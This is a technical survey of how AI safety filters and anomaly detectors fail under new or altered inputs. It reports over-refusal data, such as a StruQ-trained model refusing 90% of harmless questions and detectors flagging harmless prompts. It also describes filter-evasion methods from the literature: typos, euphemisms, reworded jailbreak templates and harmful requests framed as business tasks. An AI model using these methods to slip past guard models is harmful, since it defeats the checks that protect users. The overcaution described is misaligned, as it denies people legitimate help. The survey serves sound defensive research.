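Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss. It improved detection by 21 points on one set of email attacks but reduced it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to help detect attacks as well, so a designer can't delete it without risking worse detection.

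### Guard models on public and new prompts

Leaving a dataset out of training requires retraining the filter. Outsiders often don't know which prompts were used to train the guard models that companies have released, so they have to write new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

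| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | −57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | −45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | −37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | −26.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | −6.5 |

Each accuracy figure in that column has a margin of error of about 8 points because there were only 145 new prompts. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but larger than Granite Guardian 3.2's drop.

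The mix of prompts also affects accuracy. Only ten of the new prompts (7%) are harmless, compared with about 38% of the public ones. Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B accepted 97% of harmless prompts and caught 22% of harmful ones. If those two rates had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 24 points, which is nearly its entire drop. By the same calculation, the change in mix accounts for about 5 of the 6.5 points that Granite Guardian 3.2 lost, but only 3 of the 57 lost by Qwen3Guard, which missed a far larger share of the new attacks than of the public ones.

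One possible reason is contamination, where Qwen3Guard's training data included the public test prompts. Another is that the new prompts are harder, because many of them present a harmful request as ordinary business or research, while many of the public ones are openly harmful. Young says the data can't prove contamination and the new prompts may overrepresent styles of attack expected to succeed. A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts that are as openly harmful as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, difficulty would be the better explanation.

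Granite Guardian 3.2's small drop is also weak evidence that it is a good filter. It wrongly refused about a third of the harmless prompts and missed half of the harmful ones. The larger Granite Guardian 3.3 lost 38 points but did about as well as 3.2 on the new prompts.

Young also found that two guard models sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. This happened in 13.6% of responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% from Granite Guardian 3.2. A system that reads only the filter's verdict would not show such an answer to the user. If the software did pass it on, the user would see harmful content generated by the filter that was meant to block it.

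### Misspelled and reworded prompts

New prompts differ from old ones in many ways at once, but in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) changed only the form of each request. They tested 13 guard models, and a general-purpose model with two sets of instructions, on 100 clearly unsafe prompts. They also made the same changes to 100 safe prompts to check whether a filter was reacting to the request or to its odd form.

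The table's third column gives the share of unsafe prompts missed when an attacker chooses the most effective of five kinds of typo for each prompt. "Indirect wording" means euphemisms and hints that the researchers wrote by hand. The last column gives the range of false-alarm rates across the five kinds of typo.

| Guard model | Missed, original wording | Missed, with typos | Missed, indirect wording | Safe prompts with typos flagged |
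|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 8% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 20% | 32% | 0–2% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 48% | 49% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1% | 5% | 6% | 10–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 0% | 3% | 40–62% |

Llama Guard 3 8B was by far the most downloaded of these models. It missed 6% to 13% of the unsafe prompts with any single kind of typo, so part of its 20% miss rate comes from letting the attacker choose the kind of typo.

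The Granite Guardian models seem robust on unsafe prompts but do poorly on safe prompts that are misspelled. The smaller model flagged 3% of safe prompts when they were spelled correctly and about half when they weren't. It seems to have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of danger. It would have ranked first in a study that tested only unsafe prompts, but in use it would often block people who type carelessly or are still learning English.

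The four Granite Guardian models caught at least 98% of unsafe prompts placed inside one published jailbreak template, but most of them also flagged nearly every safe prompt placed inside it. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, the models missed between 29% and 98% of the unsafe prompts. They had probably learned to recognize the template, or something very like it.

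The test uses only 100 unsafe prompts, all of them blatant, so it can expose weaknesses in a filter but can't show that the filter is robust. Most of these changes were also fixed in advance, and attackers who tailor their prompts to a particular filter can get past it more often.

### Filters that overfit to a policy

A filter also needs a policy, a list of what it should block. A general policy covers subjects such as violence and hate speech, but a bank may also want to block messages that disclose confidential information. Many guard models take the policy as part of their input, so in principle a company can replace the policy without retraining the model.

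*Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (Liu, Baldini and colleagues, 2026) compared five guard models with the general-purpose models they were built from, giving both the same policy and prompts. The comparison shows what the safety training itself added or removed.

The scores below are F1 scores, which combine *precision* (the share of flagged prompts that break the policy) with *recall* (the share of policy-breaking prompts that the filter flags). A perfect filter scores 1.

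| Guard model | Familiar policy: guard | Familiar policy: base model | Finance policy: guard | Finance policy: base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

On the finance policy, four of the five guard models did worse than their own base models, so safety training lowered their performance on this measure. But even the weakest filter still caught violations that a bank with no filter would miss.

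Llama Guard 3 8B is the clearest case of a filter doing worse than its base model. Both had about 80% precision, but the filter caught 55% of violations and the base model caught 83%. ShieldGemma 2B is harder to judge because it caught fewer violations than its base model (48% against 72%) but also raised fewer false alarms. A company that cares most about avoiding false alarms might still prefer it.

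Liu and colleagues suspected that guard models memorize the training policy instead of using the one they are given. To make memorizing less useful, they removed one to five random categories from the policy that accompanied each training prompt. They also had another language model rewrite definitions or add a category so that the new policy prohibited a prompt the old one allowed. The same prompt could then have different correct answers, depending on the policy.

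On the finance policy, a one-billion-parameter Llama model had an F1 score of 0.54 with no safety training, 0.71 with ordinary safety training and 0.83 with the repair. Repeating the original examples to make the training set equally large gave only 0.67, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Both parts of the repair were necessary. Removing categories without rewriting definitions gave 0.77, while rewriting definitions alone made the model flag everything.

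The repair worked less well on Gemma-2-2B. Ordinary training lowered the model's score from 0.81 to 0.75, and the repair raised it to 0.80. On a third dataset of prompts that a model should refuse, the repaired version caught 57%, compared with 64% for the ordinarily trained version and 74% for the base model.

Training a filter on more policies seems to help mainly with similar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), training a filter on policies from one benchmark raised its score on that benchmark's test prompts from 64.78 to 70.26, but improved its scores on two other benchmarks only slightly. *LPG* (2026) reports that filters tied to a fixed list of risks do much worse when the list changes.

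*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a filter that checks whether an AI agent browsing the web follows a policy. When the filter was trained on four subject areas and tested on a fifth, average accuracy fell only from about 93% to 90.8%. But all five areas belong to the same benchmark, so the examples may share a style even when the subject is new. Fomin warns that holding out one dataset for testing understates the problem when the other datasets were made in the same way.

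### Harmless prompts that look suspicious

A filter can also fail by blocking harmless prompts, which researchers call *over-defense*. When a language model declines to answer such prompts, they call it *over-refusal*, though many use the terms loosely.

Comparing the number of harmless prompts a filter blocks with the number of attacks it stops is more useful than measuring only the share of harmless prompts that get through. By the latter measure, any filter with a single false alarm backfires, because a system without a filter blocks nothing. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack that would otherwise succeed, and the filter catches 70% of attacks. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it blocks about 14 harmless prompts for each attack it stops. With a rate of 33%, it blocks about 470. The filter backfires if blocking those prompts does more harm than the attack would have done. A bank protecting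 customer accounts and a website answering cooking questions could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same filter.

A false-alarm rate of 33% is plausible for some kinds of prompt. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained several prompt-injection detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security and related subjects. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on its ordinary test set but blocked about a third of the 872 harmless prompts that came from public collections. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the detector would block ordinary users.

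Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of their detectors kept an F1 score of 0.95 or higher and blocked no more than 10% of these public prompts.

The researchers then added harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on 600 test prompts written to their own guidelines, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. Adding more examples of the same kind didn't help. A designer who had tested only on the 600 prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Examples closer to the public prompts might work better, but nobody has tested that.

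The same detectors performed differently when the subject of the prompts changed. A detector based on a small language model caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about computer code, although it caught nearly all of them in prompts on other subjects. A simpler detector based on word counts caught as many attacks as before in legal prompts but flagged 25% of the harmless ones. A single accuracy figure would hide whether a detector was missing attacks or flagging harmless prompts.

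Filters raise some false alarms because harmless prompts contain words that are common in attacks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary harmless prompts with 113 harmless prompts that contain three such words. The false alarm rate rose from 13.8% to 53.9% for ProtectAI's detector and from 9.1% to 58.5% for LakeraGuard, a commercial filter. For Meta's PromptGuard 2, it rose only from 7.4% to 11.5%.

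These two groups of prompts may differ in other ways, so the team also removed the suspicious words from the 113 prompts. ProtectAI's false alarms fell to 23.8% and PromptGuard 2's to 1.7%, which is good evidence that the words caused most of these two filters' false alarms. LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of the prompts, so something else about them must have caused most of its false alarms.

Guard models built to detect harmful content do much better on such prompts. On harmless prompts with three suspicious words, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 10.6% for Granite Guardian, 3.5% for Qwen3Guard, 2.7% for Llama Guard 4 and none for its own model. This may be because the words come from prompt injections, which these filters were not mainly trained to detect. But a newer filter in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also flagged only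 4.8% of harmless prompts with violent-sounding words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Over-defense is therefore avoidable, at least on these tests. It is less certain that such filters would do as well on Shire and Kim's public prompts, since those don't depend on a few planted words.

Some designers train the language model itself to resist prompt injection instead of adding a separate filter. The harm from this training is easy to measure against an undefended model, and it can be large. Li and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An ordinary Llama-3 model refused to answer 4% of the second questions and got 62% right. After training with a defense called StruQ, it refused 90% and got 5% right. The training examples often place the attack near the end of the prompt, and the model seems to have learned to treat whatever comes late as an attack.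 StruQ is meant to make a model ignore instructions in text supplied as data, so the result may depend on how the researchers laid out the two questions. But accuracy on the first question also fell, from 68% to 60%.

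## Tests of anomaly detectors on new anomalies and harmless changes

An anomaly detector can miss new anomalies that look more normal than the ones its designers tested. It can also flag normal inputs that look different for a harmless reason, such as photos of good parts taken in dimmer light. A standard test won't reveal either problem if its anomalies come from an unrelated dataset and its normal inputs come from the same source as the training data.

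Many detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning they compute their scores from an already trained classifier. The simplest, *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), treats an input as unusual if the classifier gives even the most likely class a low probability. *Maximum logit score* (MLS) uses the largest raw output, before the classifier converts its outputs to probabilities. Both methods assume that a classifier is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Other detectors use the classifier's *features*, the internal numbers from which it computes its outputs. KNN, for example, measures how far an input's features are from those of the nearest training examples.

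### Photograph detectors on medical images

Designers developed most post-hoc detectors on everyday photographs. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 of them on medical images. They trained one classifier to recognize dividing cells in tissue slides, one to name the instrument in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one to tell healthy brain scans from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The "near" anomalies, which resembled the training images, included cells from other cancers, instruments from other operations, and brains with strokes or tumors. The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on these near anomalies.

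| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns (features from many layers) | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| ViM (features and outputs) | 0.627 | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.807 |
| KNN (features) | 0.616 | 0.554 | 0.977 | 0.716 |
| SCALE (features and outputs) | 0.557 | 0.390 | 0.843 | 0.597 |
| MSP (outputs) | 0.559 | 0.502 | 0.535 | 0.532 |
| MLS (outputs) | 0.566 | 0.402 | 0.495 | 0.487 |

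At a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, MSP missed 92% of the near anomalies on average, and ViM missed 49%. Flagging 5% of all images at random would miss 95% of the anomalies.

Nine of the 24 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5 on the near anomalies in the surgical benchmark, and 18 did on its "far" anomalies, which were images of bowel polyps and eye operations. If a hospital had an expert check the tenth of its images that such a detector scored as most unusual, the expert would usually find more anomalies by checking a random tenth instead.

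When the surgical classifier labeled an instrument "grasper", its confidence averaged 79% in familiar images and 94% in images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs. The robotic instruments' features lay close to those of real graspers, and the classifier seems to have used the label for anything that didn't clearly fit another. Detectors based on its outputs averaged an AUROC of 0.337 on the robotic images.

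MDSEns's high average is misleading because most of the anomalies came with a change of scanner or staining method. MDSEns detects such changes easily because it uses early layers of the network, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colors. It did much worse on cells from a different cancer that the same institute had photographed with the same scanner. It also sets its layer weights using examples of anomalies, which a hospital may not have.

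Feature-based detectors did better than output-based ones in all three benchmarks. According to the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*, feature-based detectors averaged 0.71 on surgical video and 0.92 on brain scans, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 for output-based detectors. On everyday photographs, output-based detectors tend to do better. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the features of normal images closer together, but they haven't tested this.

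The exact scores are uncertain because each benchmark uses a single trained classifier. In the surgical benchmark, all the normal test images come from one operation. If that operation looked unusual, many detectors would have scored its images as anomalies, which would have lowered their AUROC.

### Detectors tuned to one training recipe

A detector can also fail on familiar kinds of anomalies if the underlying classifier is trained differently. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50. All the versions learned from the same ImageNet photographs, but their training methods differed, with variations such as altered or blended images and adversarial training. The eight sets of anomalies ranged from object categories similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

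Average detection improved with classifier accuracy only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 recipe. Among more accurate models, it declined slightly. The decline is too weak (a rank correlation of −0.08) to support a warning against accurate classifiers, but it shows that above 76%, greater accuracy no longer brings the better detection that designers often assume it will.

The combination of detector and recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone, so changing the recipe can change which detector works best. Only the kind of anomaly explained more of the variation, at 34%.

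ReAct limits unusually large values in the network's features before computing a score. It works well on the original ResNet-50, where designers probably developed it, but newer training recipes change how large those values are. SCALE, which also adjusts the features, had the best average rank across the 56 models, but its results varied widely. GRAM records how features vary together at several depths of the network and checks whether a new input falls outside the range seen in training. It was more stable than SCALE, with an average AUROC only 1.7 points lower across all recipes than on the original ResNet-50.

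Adversarial training can also weaken anomaly detection. In a comparison of networks whose training was otherwise the same, average AUROC fell from about 0.89 for those trained with no attack to about 0.74 for those trained against large L2 changes. Classification accuracy also fell, from 76% to 56%. A designer who combines the two defenses can't assume each will work as well as it did alone.

### Classifiers that learned from wrong labels

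Label errors can weaken a detector that never uses the labels directly, because they change the classifier it computes its scores from. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund studied this in *A noisy elephant in the room*, using 20 post-hoc detectors and 396 classifiers. They trained the classifiers on correct labels, on real label errors, and on artificial errors at the same rates. The real errors came from the relabeled CIFAR photographs and Clothing1M, both described earlier.

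When 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels contained human errors, the median AUROC fell by more than 5%. The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores of three detectors, each paired with the classifier that suited it best.

| Detector | Correct labels | 9% human errors | 40% human errors | 40% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.825 | 0.801 |
| KNN | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.841 |
| GRAM | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.880 |

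The classifier's designers assumed that its training labels were correct, and the detector's designers assumed that the classifier would be confident about familiar inputs. When the labels are wrong, both assumptions fail. The classifier makes more mistakes on familiar images, often with low confidence, and MSP then confuses these images with anomalies. Its median AUROC for separating misclassified normal images from anomalies was about 0.5, no better than guessing. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer normal images, but improving accuracy didn't raise this AUROC.

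Krumpl and colleagues found the same weakness in classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet labels. MSP separated anomalies from correctly classified images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.677. GRAM scored 0.897 on both. Whether this counts against MSP depends on the detector's purpose. A hospital that wants a doctor to review every doubtful prediction benefits from a detector that also flags the classifier's mistakes. MSP separated mistakes from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.848, while GRAM scored 0.500.

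Random errors generally hurt the detectors more than human errors at the same rate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that with human errors, a classifier can learn to lower its confidence only on the classes or images that people confuse, whereas random errors lower its confidence on everything. They recommend random errors as a worst-case test. But on Clothing1M, 15 of the 20 detectors had lower best scores with the real errors than with random ones, so a detector that does well with random errors may still do badly with real ones.

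Stopping training early improved detection for nearly every method. The team did not test whether label-noise correction would also help, but names that test as a natural next step.

### Normal images that look different

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Reliable?*, Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022) ran an early test of harmless changes. They trained detectors on one class of CIFAR-10, such as cats, and treated the other nine classes as anomalies. Then they added rotated, flipped, cropped and recolored images of the training class to the test set and counted them as normal. They called the result CIFAR-10-R and made a similar set, MVTec-R, from MVTec AD, a standard collection of photographs of products with and without defects.

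| Detector on CIFAR-10 | Standard test | With altered normal images |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.943 | 0.490 |
| Features from a large vision transformer (ViT-L/16) | 0.965 | 0.778 |
| Features from ResNet-50 | 0.754 | 0.698 |

The paper's headline drop of up to 45% applies only to CSI. CSI uses rotated copies of normal images as artificial anomalies during training, so it learns to flag what this test counts as normal. The drop may also be exaggerated, because the test may have left out the unaltered images, which CSI ranks well. For three of the ten classes, CSI's reported score is lower than would be possible with those images included. If the test did leave them out, adding them back would raise CSI's average score from 0.49 to about 0.57.

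Khazaie and colleagues also argue that higher scores on the standard test come with poorer generalization, based on ResNet-50 features losing the fewest points. But the vision transformer still scored higher on the altered images, so it is the better choice of the two.

On MVTec-R, five detectors lost 25 to 27 points. Some of the alterations may not be harmless on a production line. If a machine always places parts at the same angle, a rotated part may be a fault, and the detector should flag it.

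Researchers disagree about how to treat altered images of familiar objects. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the *full-spectrum* test, which counts these images as normal and measures how well a detector separates them from new classes. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to measure separately how well a detector flags altered images, because a medical classifier trained on few images may fail on scans from a new machine. The right choice depends on whether the classifier still works on the altered images, since an alarm wastes an expert's time if it does and can prevent a wrong diagnosis if it doesn't.

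### Lighting, camera angle and real defects

Newer industrial benchmarks combine real defects with real changes in how the objects are photographed. MVTec AD 2 shows eight kinds of product under at least four lighting conditions each, and AeBAD varies the background, lighting and camera angle. *SPARC* (2026) reports that PatchCore, a detector that compares small areas of an image with stored normal examples, has an AUROC of 0.991 on the original MVTec AD but 0.710 on AeBAD.

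Changed conditions probably don't explain most of that gap. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested detectors on AeBAD with and without those changes, and on other industrial datasets with artificial noise, blur, color shifts and perspective changes.

| Detector | Other datasets, unchanged | Other datasets, artificial changes | AeBAD, unchanged | AeBAD, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.916 | 0.744 | 0.719 | 0.703 |
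| RD | 0.907 | 0.486 | 0.807 | 0.770 |
| MMR | 0.912 | 0.652 | 0.848 | 0.818 |

PatchCore scored only 0.719 on AeBAD before anything changed, so the products and their defects must themselves be harder. The real changes lowered the three detectors' scores by 1.6 to 3.7 points, while the artificial ones lowered them by 17 to 42. A designer who tested only artificial changes could therefore reject a detector that would work well enough in the factory. The averages may hide harder cases, though, since *SPARC* points to substantial losses on AeBAD when the camera angle changes.

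Results on MVTec AD 2 depend on how researchers measure the effect of lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compared scores within each lighting condition and found that one version of the detector lost 2.6 points of AUROC in dim light and gained 0.7 in bright light. *SuperAD* (2025) notes that another detector, MSFlow, lost 51% of its score for locating defects when the test mixed several lighting conditions.

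The tests use different detectors and measures, but mixing lighting conditions may explain part of the difference in results. A uniform rise in scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a test within one lighting condition can't detect it. In a mixed test, good parts in dim light may score above defective parts in normal light. A factory that uses one threshold all day has the same problem if its lighting changes.

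*Renormaly* (2026) reports that a few normal images from the new setup recover most of the accuracy lost to the change, without retraining the detector. The features can still separate defects from good parts, but the stored examples no longer match what a good part looks like. Someone must still notice the change and confirm that the new images are normal.

Another approach is to train a classifier instead of comparing images with stored examples. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, trained one on normal images and on edited copies with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. Its AUROC fell only from 94.9% to 94.1% when they altered the capture conditions. On unaltered images it scored 1.5 to 2.8 points below two leading detectors, so a factory with stable cameras might do better with one of those. The edited copies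 are also an error model, since a language model proposes the faults they show.

### When unfamiliar images look more normal

Some detectors use a *generative model*, a network that learns how probable different images are. Flagging the images to which the model assigns a low probability density can select familiar images instead of unfamiliar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

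A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a normal image consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of its density is

log p(x) = −½ Σ xᵢ² + constant.

The squared values in a typical training image add up to about 3,072, and the sum is between 2,800 and 3,350 for almost every image. In unfamiliar images whose values have half the standard deviation, the squares add up to only about 768, so the log density is higher than a typical training image's by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152. Even though the model is perfectly accurate, it assigns these unfamiliar images a higher density than nearly any training image. A completely gray image, with every value at 0, would have the highest density, although the model would almost never generate one.

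In this example, the detector could flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones. For real images, the 2018 paper notes that other scores and training procedures can work. More training would not necessarily help, because the paper's analysis predicts the reversal for one family of models whatever settings they learn. The tested models seemed to capture low-level statistics of the images more than their content.

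Reversed scores also occur in *class-split tests*, in which researchers train a detector on nine of a dataset's ten classes and use the tenth as the anomaly. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) used each class in turn as the anomaly. They ran three standard detectors on raw pixels and on short codes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses images.

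To find out why some scores reversed, the team measured *neighborhood leakage*. For each image i with class yᵢ, they found its k nearest neighbors and calculated

ℓ(i) = (number of neighbors whose class is not yᵢ) / k.

If seven of a cat image's ten nearest neighbors belong to other classes, its leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage is the average over all images. If ten equally common classes were completely mixed, the dataset's leakage would be about 0.9.

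| Dataset | Input to the detector | Leakage | Share of tests with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% |
| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% |

On CIFAR-10, about half the classes looked more normal to the detectors than the classes they had trained on. Reversing the score doesn't solve this, because it would raise the AUROC from 0.4 to 0.6 for one class but lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 for another. In use, nobody can choose the right direction without knowing in advance which kind of anomaly will arrive, and that isn't known.

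Leakage is a useful warning, but it can't predict the result precisely, since the two Fashion-MNIST rows have almost the same leakage and very different reversal rates. The test also used simple inputs, and features from a large pretrained network might separate the classes much better. The vision transformer's high scores on CIFAR-10 suggest this, though only one class was normal in that test. Because leakage depends on the features, a designer should measure it on the ones the detector will use.

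Some might suggest using a stronger detector. Ascárate and colleagues argue that a higher score on labeled classes wouldn't prove that the detector can recognize unfamiliar inputs in general, because when classes overlap this much, the test measures where the classes happen to lie.

### Benchmarks that reward weak detectors

Flawed benchmarks can hide a bad error model. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, Wu and Keogh (2021) examined popular collections of sensor readings and other measurements over time. They found many anomalies that a single line of code could detect, unrealistically frequent anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies concentrated near the end of a recording. Because of that last flaw, a detector can score better just by rating later readings as more suspicious.

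Another problem is a scoring rule called *point adjustment*, which greatly favors detectors that raise scattered alarms. If a detector flags even one moment of an anomaly, the rule counts every moment of that anomaly as detected. The reasoning is that an operator needs only one alarm to notice an incident.

Take a recording of 1,000 moments that includes one anomaly lasting 100 moments. Detector A flags 2% of all moments at random, which on average means two moments of the anomaly and 18 normal ones. Detector B flags 60 moments of the anomaly and 30 normal ones. The F1 score is

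F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

| Detector | F1 without adjustment | F1 with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A, random alarms | 4 / (4 + 18 + 98) = 0.03 | 200 / (200 + 18 + 0) = 0.92 |
| B, real detection | 120 / (120 + 30 + 40) = 0.63 | 200 / (200 + 30 + 0) = 0.87 |

Point adjustment ranks A, the random detector, first. This result is likely because A has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of the anomaly's 100 moments, and point adjustment then counts the whole anomaly as detected. Random alarms are more likely to hit longer anomalies. Scoring a random detector alongside the real ones would reveal the problem.

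Benchmarks made of ordinary data tables have related weaknesses. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Rothlauf and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles. It scores each row by the fraction of its values that fall in the lowest or highest 5% of the training data. A row with extreme values in two of ten columns scores 0.2.

On ADBench, a widely used collection of datasets, Quantiles had the second-best average rank among five methods, ahead of two deep-learning detectors. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because none of that point's individual values is extreme. A detector can therefore rank well on average and still miss some kinds of anomalies entirely. The differences between Quantiles and the other methods weren't statistically significant, so its rank doesn't prove that it is as good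 as they are.

Röchner and colleagues propose replacing the single average with a limited number of *scenarios*, each defined by the kind of anomaly, the kind of data, the time available and the purpose. A fraud detection test, for example, would include anomalies that change as criminals adapt, and would measure false alarms and response time. For checking medical records, finding several different causes of error might matter more than finding many errors with the same cause. Scenarios would make it easier to see which assumptions a detector depends on, but they would still need realistic examples, and the team says choosing those requires experts from each field.

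### Rankings that survived better tests

Röchner and colleagues cite several comparisons on data tables in which two older, simpler methods, KNN and Isolation Forest, matched or beat newer ones. Isolation Forest looks for points that a few random splits of the data can isolate. In one comparison, KNN ranked first on anomalies far from all normal data, while the only two neural-network methods ranked last.

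Rankings of image detectors have been less stable. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier on sample outliers, came first on standard small-image tests but struggled on larger tests. In the small-image tests, the sample outliers had resembled the test anomalies. MLS still did well on the larger tests, which used photographs, but that success didn't carry over to medical images, where it averaged 0.487 on the near anomalies in *OpenMIBOOD*.

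Detectors that use features have the best record across different kinds of change. KNN and GRAM outperformed MSP under both wrong labels and new training recipes, and KNN also did better on medical images. Both can still fail badly. KNN's AUROC was 0.378 on the far anomalies in surgical video. In the label-error study, GRAM did well with a ResNet classifier but often scored below 0.5 with two other architectures, and Krumpl and colleagues' main results cover only ResNet-50.

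Gutbrod and colleagues think ViM comes closest to working on both medical images and photographs. Its average AUROC was 0.807 on the near medical anomalies and 0.721 on the ImageNet benchmark. An AUROC of 0.721 means that ViM would rate a random normal image as more anomalous than a random anomaly about 28% of the time.

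## Re-evaluations by attackers who know the defense

Attackers can study a defense before trying to get past it, so researchers test a published defense by learning how it works, designing an attack against it and measuring its protection again. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) require such an adaptive attack to come after the designers have fully specified the defense and to stay within the threat model.

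This test keeps the attacker within the limits the designers set, unlike the earlier ones, which changed the norm or the kind of attack. If the designers promised robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 8, the new attack also stays within 8. If the defense fails, its designers underestimated how well an attacker would search among the changes they had correctly anticipated.

These re-evaluations test the worst case. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring a defense by the best attack on each image, like the earlier tests that counted an image as a success for the defense only if the network resisted every attack. The score doesn't estimate how often everyday attacks succeed, since many attackers won't know how the defense works. It also can't prove that a defense is robust, because a better attack may exist.

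### Defenses for image classifiers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors try to flag altered images so the system can reject them. Carlini and Wagner considered one attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows how its designers trained it, and one who knows everything about it.

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack algorithm, which made six detectors much less effective than reported even when the attacker didn't know about the defense. One detector had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger algorithm, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of unaltered images. None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker who had full knowledge of the defense. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

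Some detectors relied on accidents of the data. One worked on MNIST because pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always zero, and the usual attacks changed those pixels. It could not distinguish altered CIFAR-10 photographs from unaltered ones. Another detector measured how typical an image's features were, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. The most successful detector, which Carlini and Wagner called the only one "not completely broken," repeated each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them.

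A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to be robust to a fully informed attacker but had no mathematical proof of it. Seven of them made the slope of the loss useless to standard attack algorithms, as the L-infinity network for MNIST had done. Using better attacks, the team defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, performed as their designers had reported.

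Designers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated 13 defenses from three leading conferences. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample. They defeated all 13, and most of the defenses added no robustness. The designers of 12 confirmed the results.

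The original tests often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without adapting it to the new one. Automated tools had a similar weakness. AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks, had only partly succeeded against two defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

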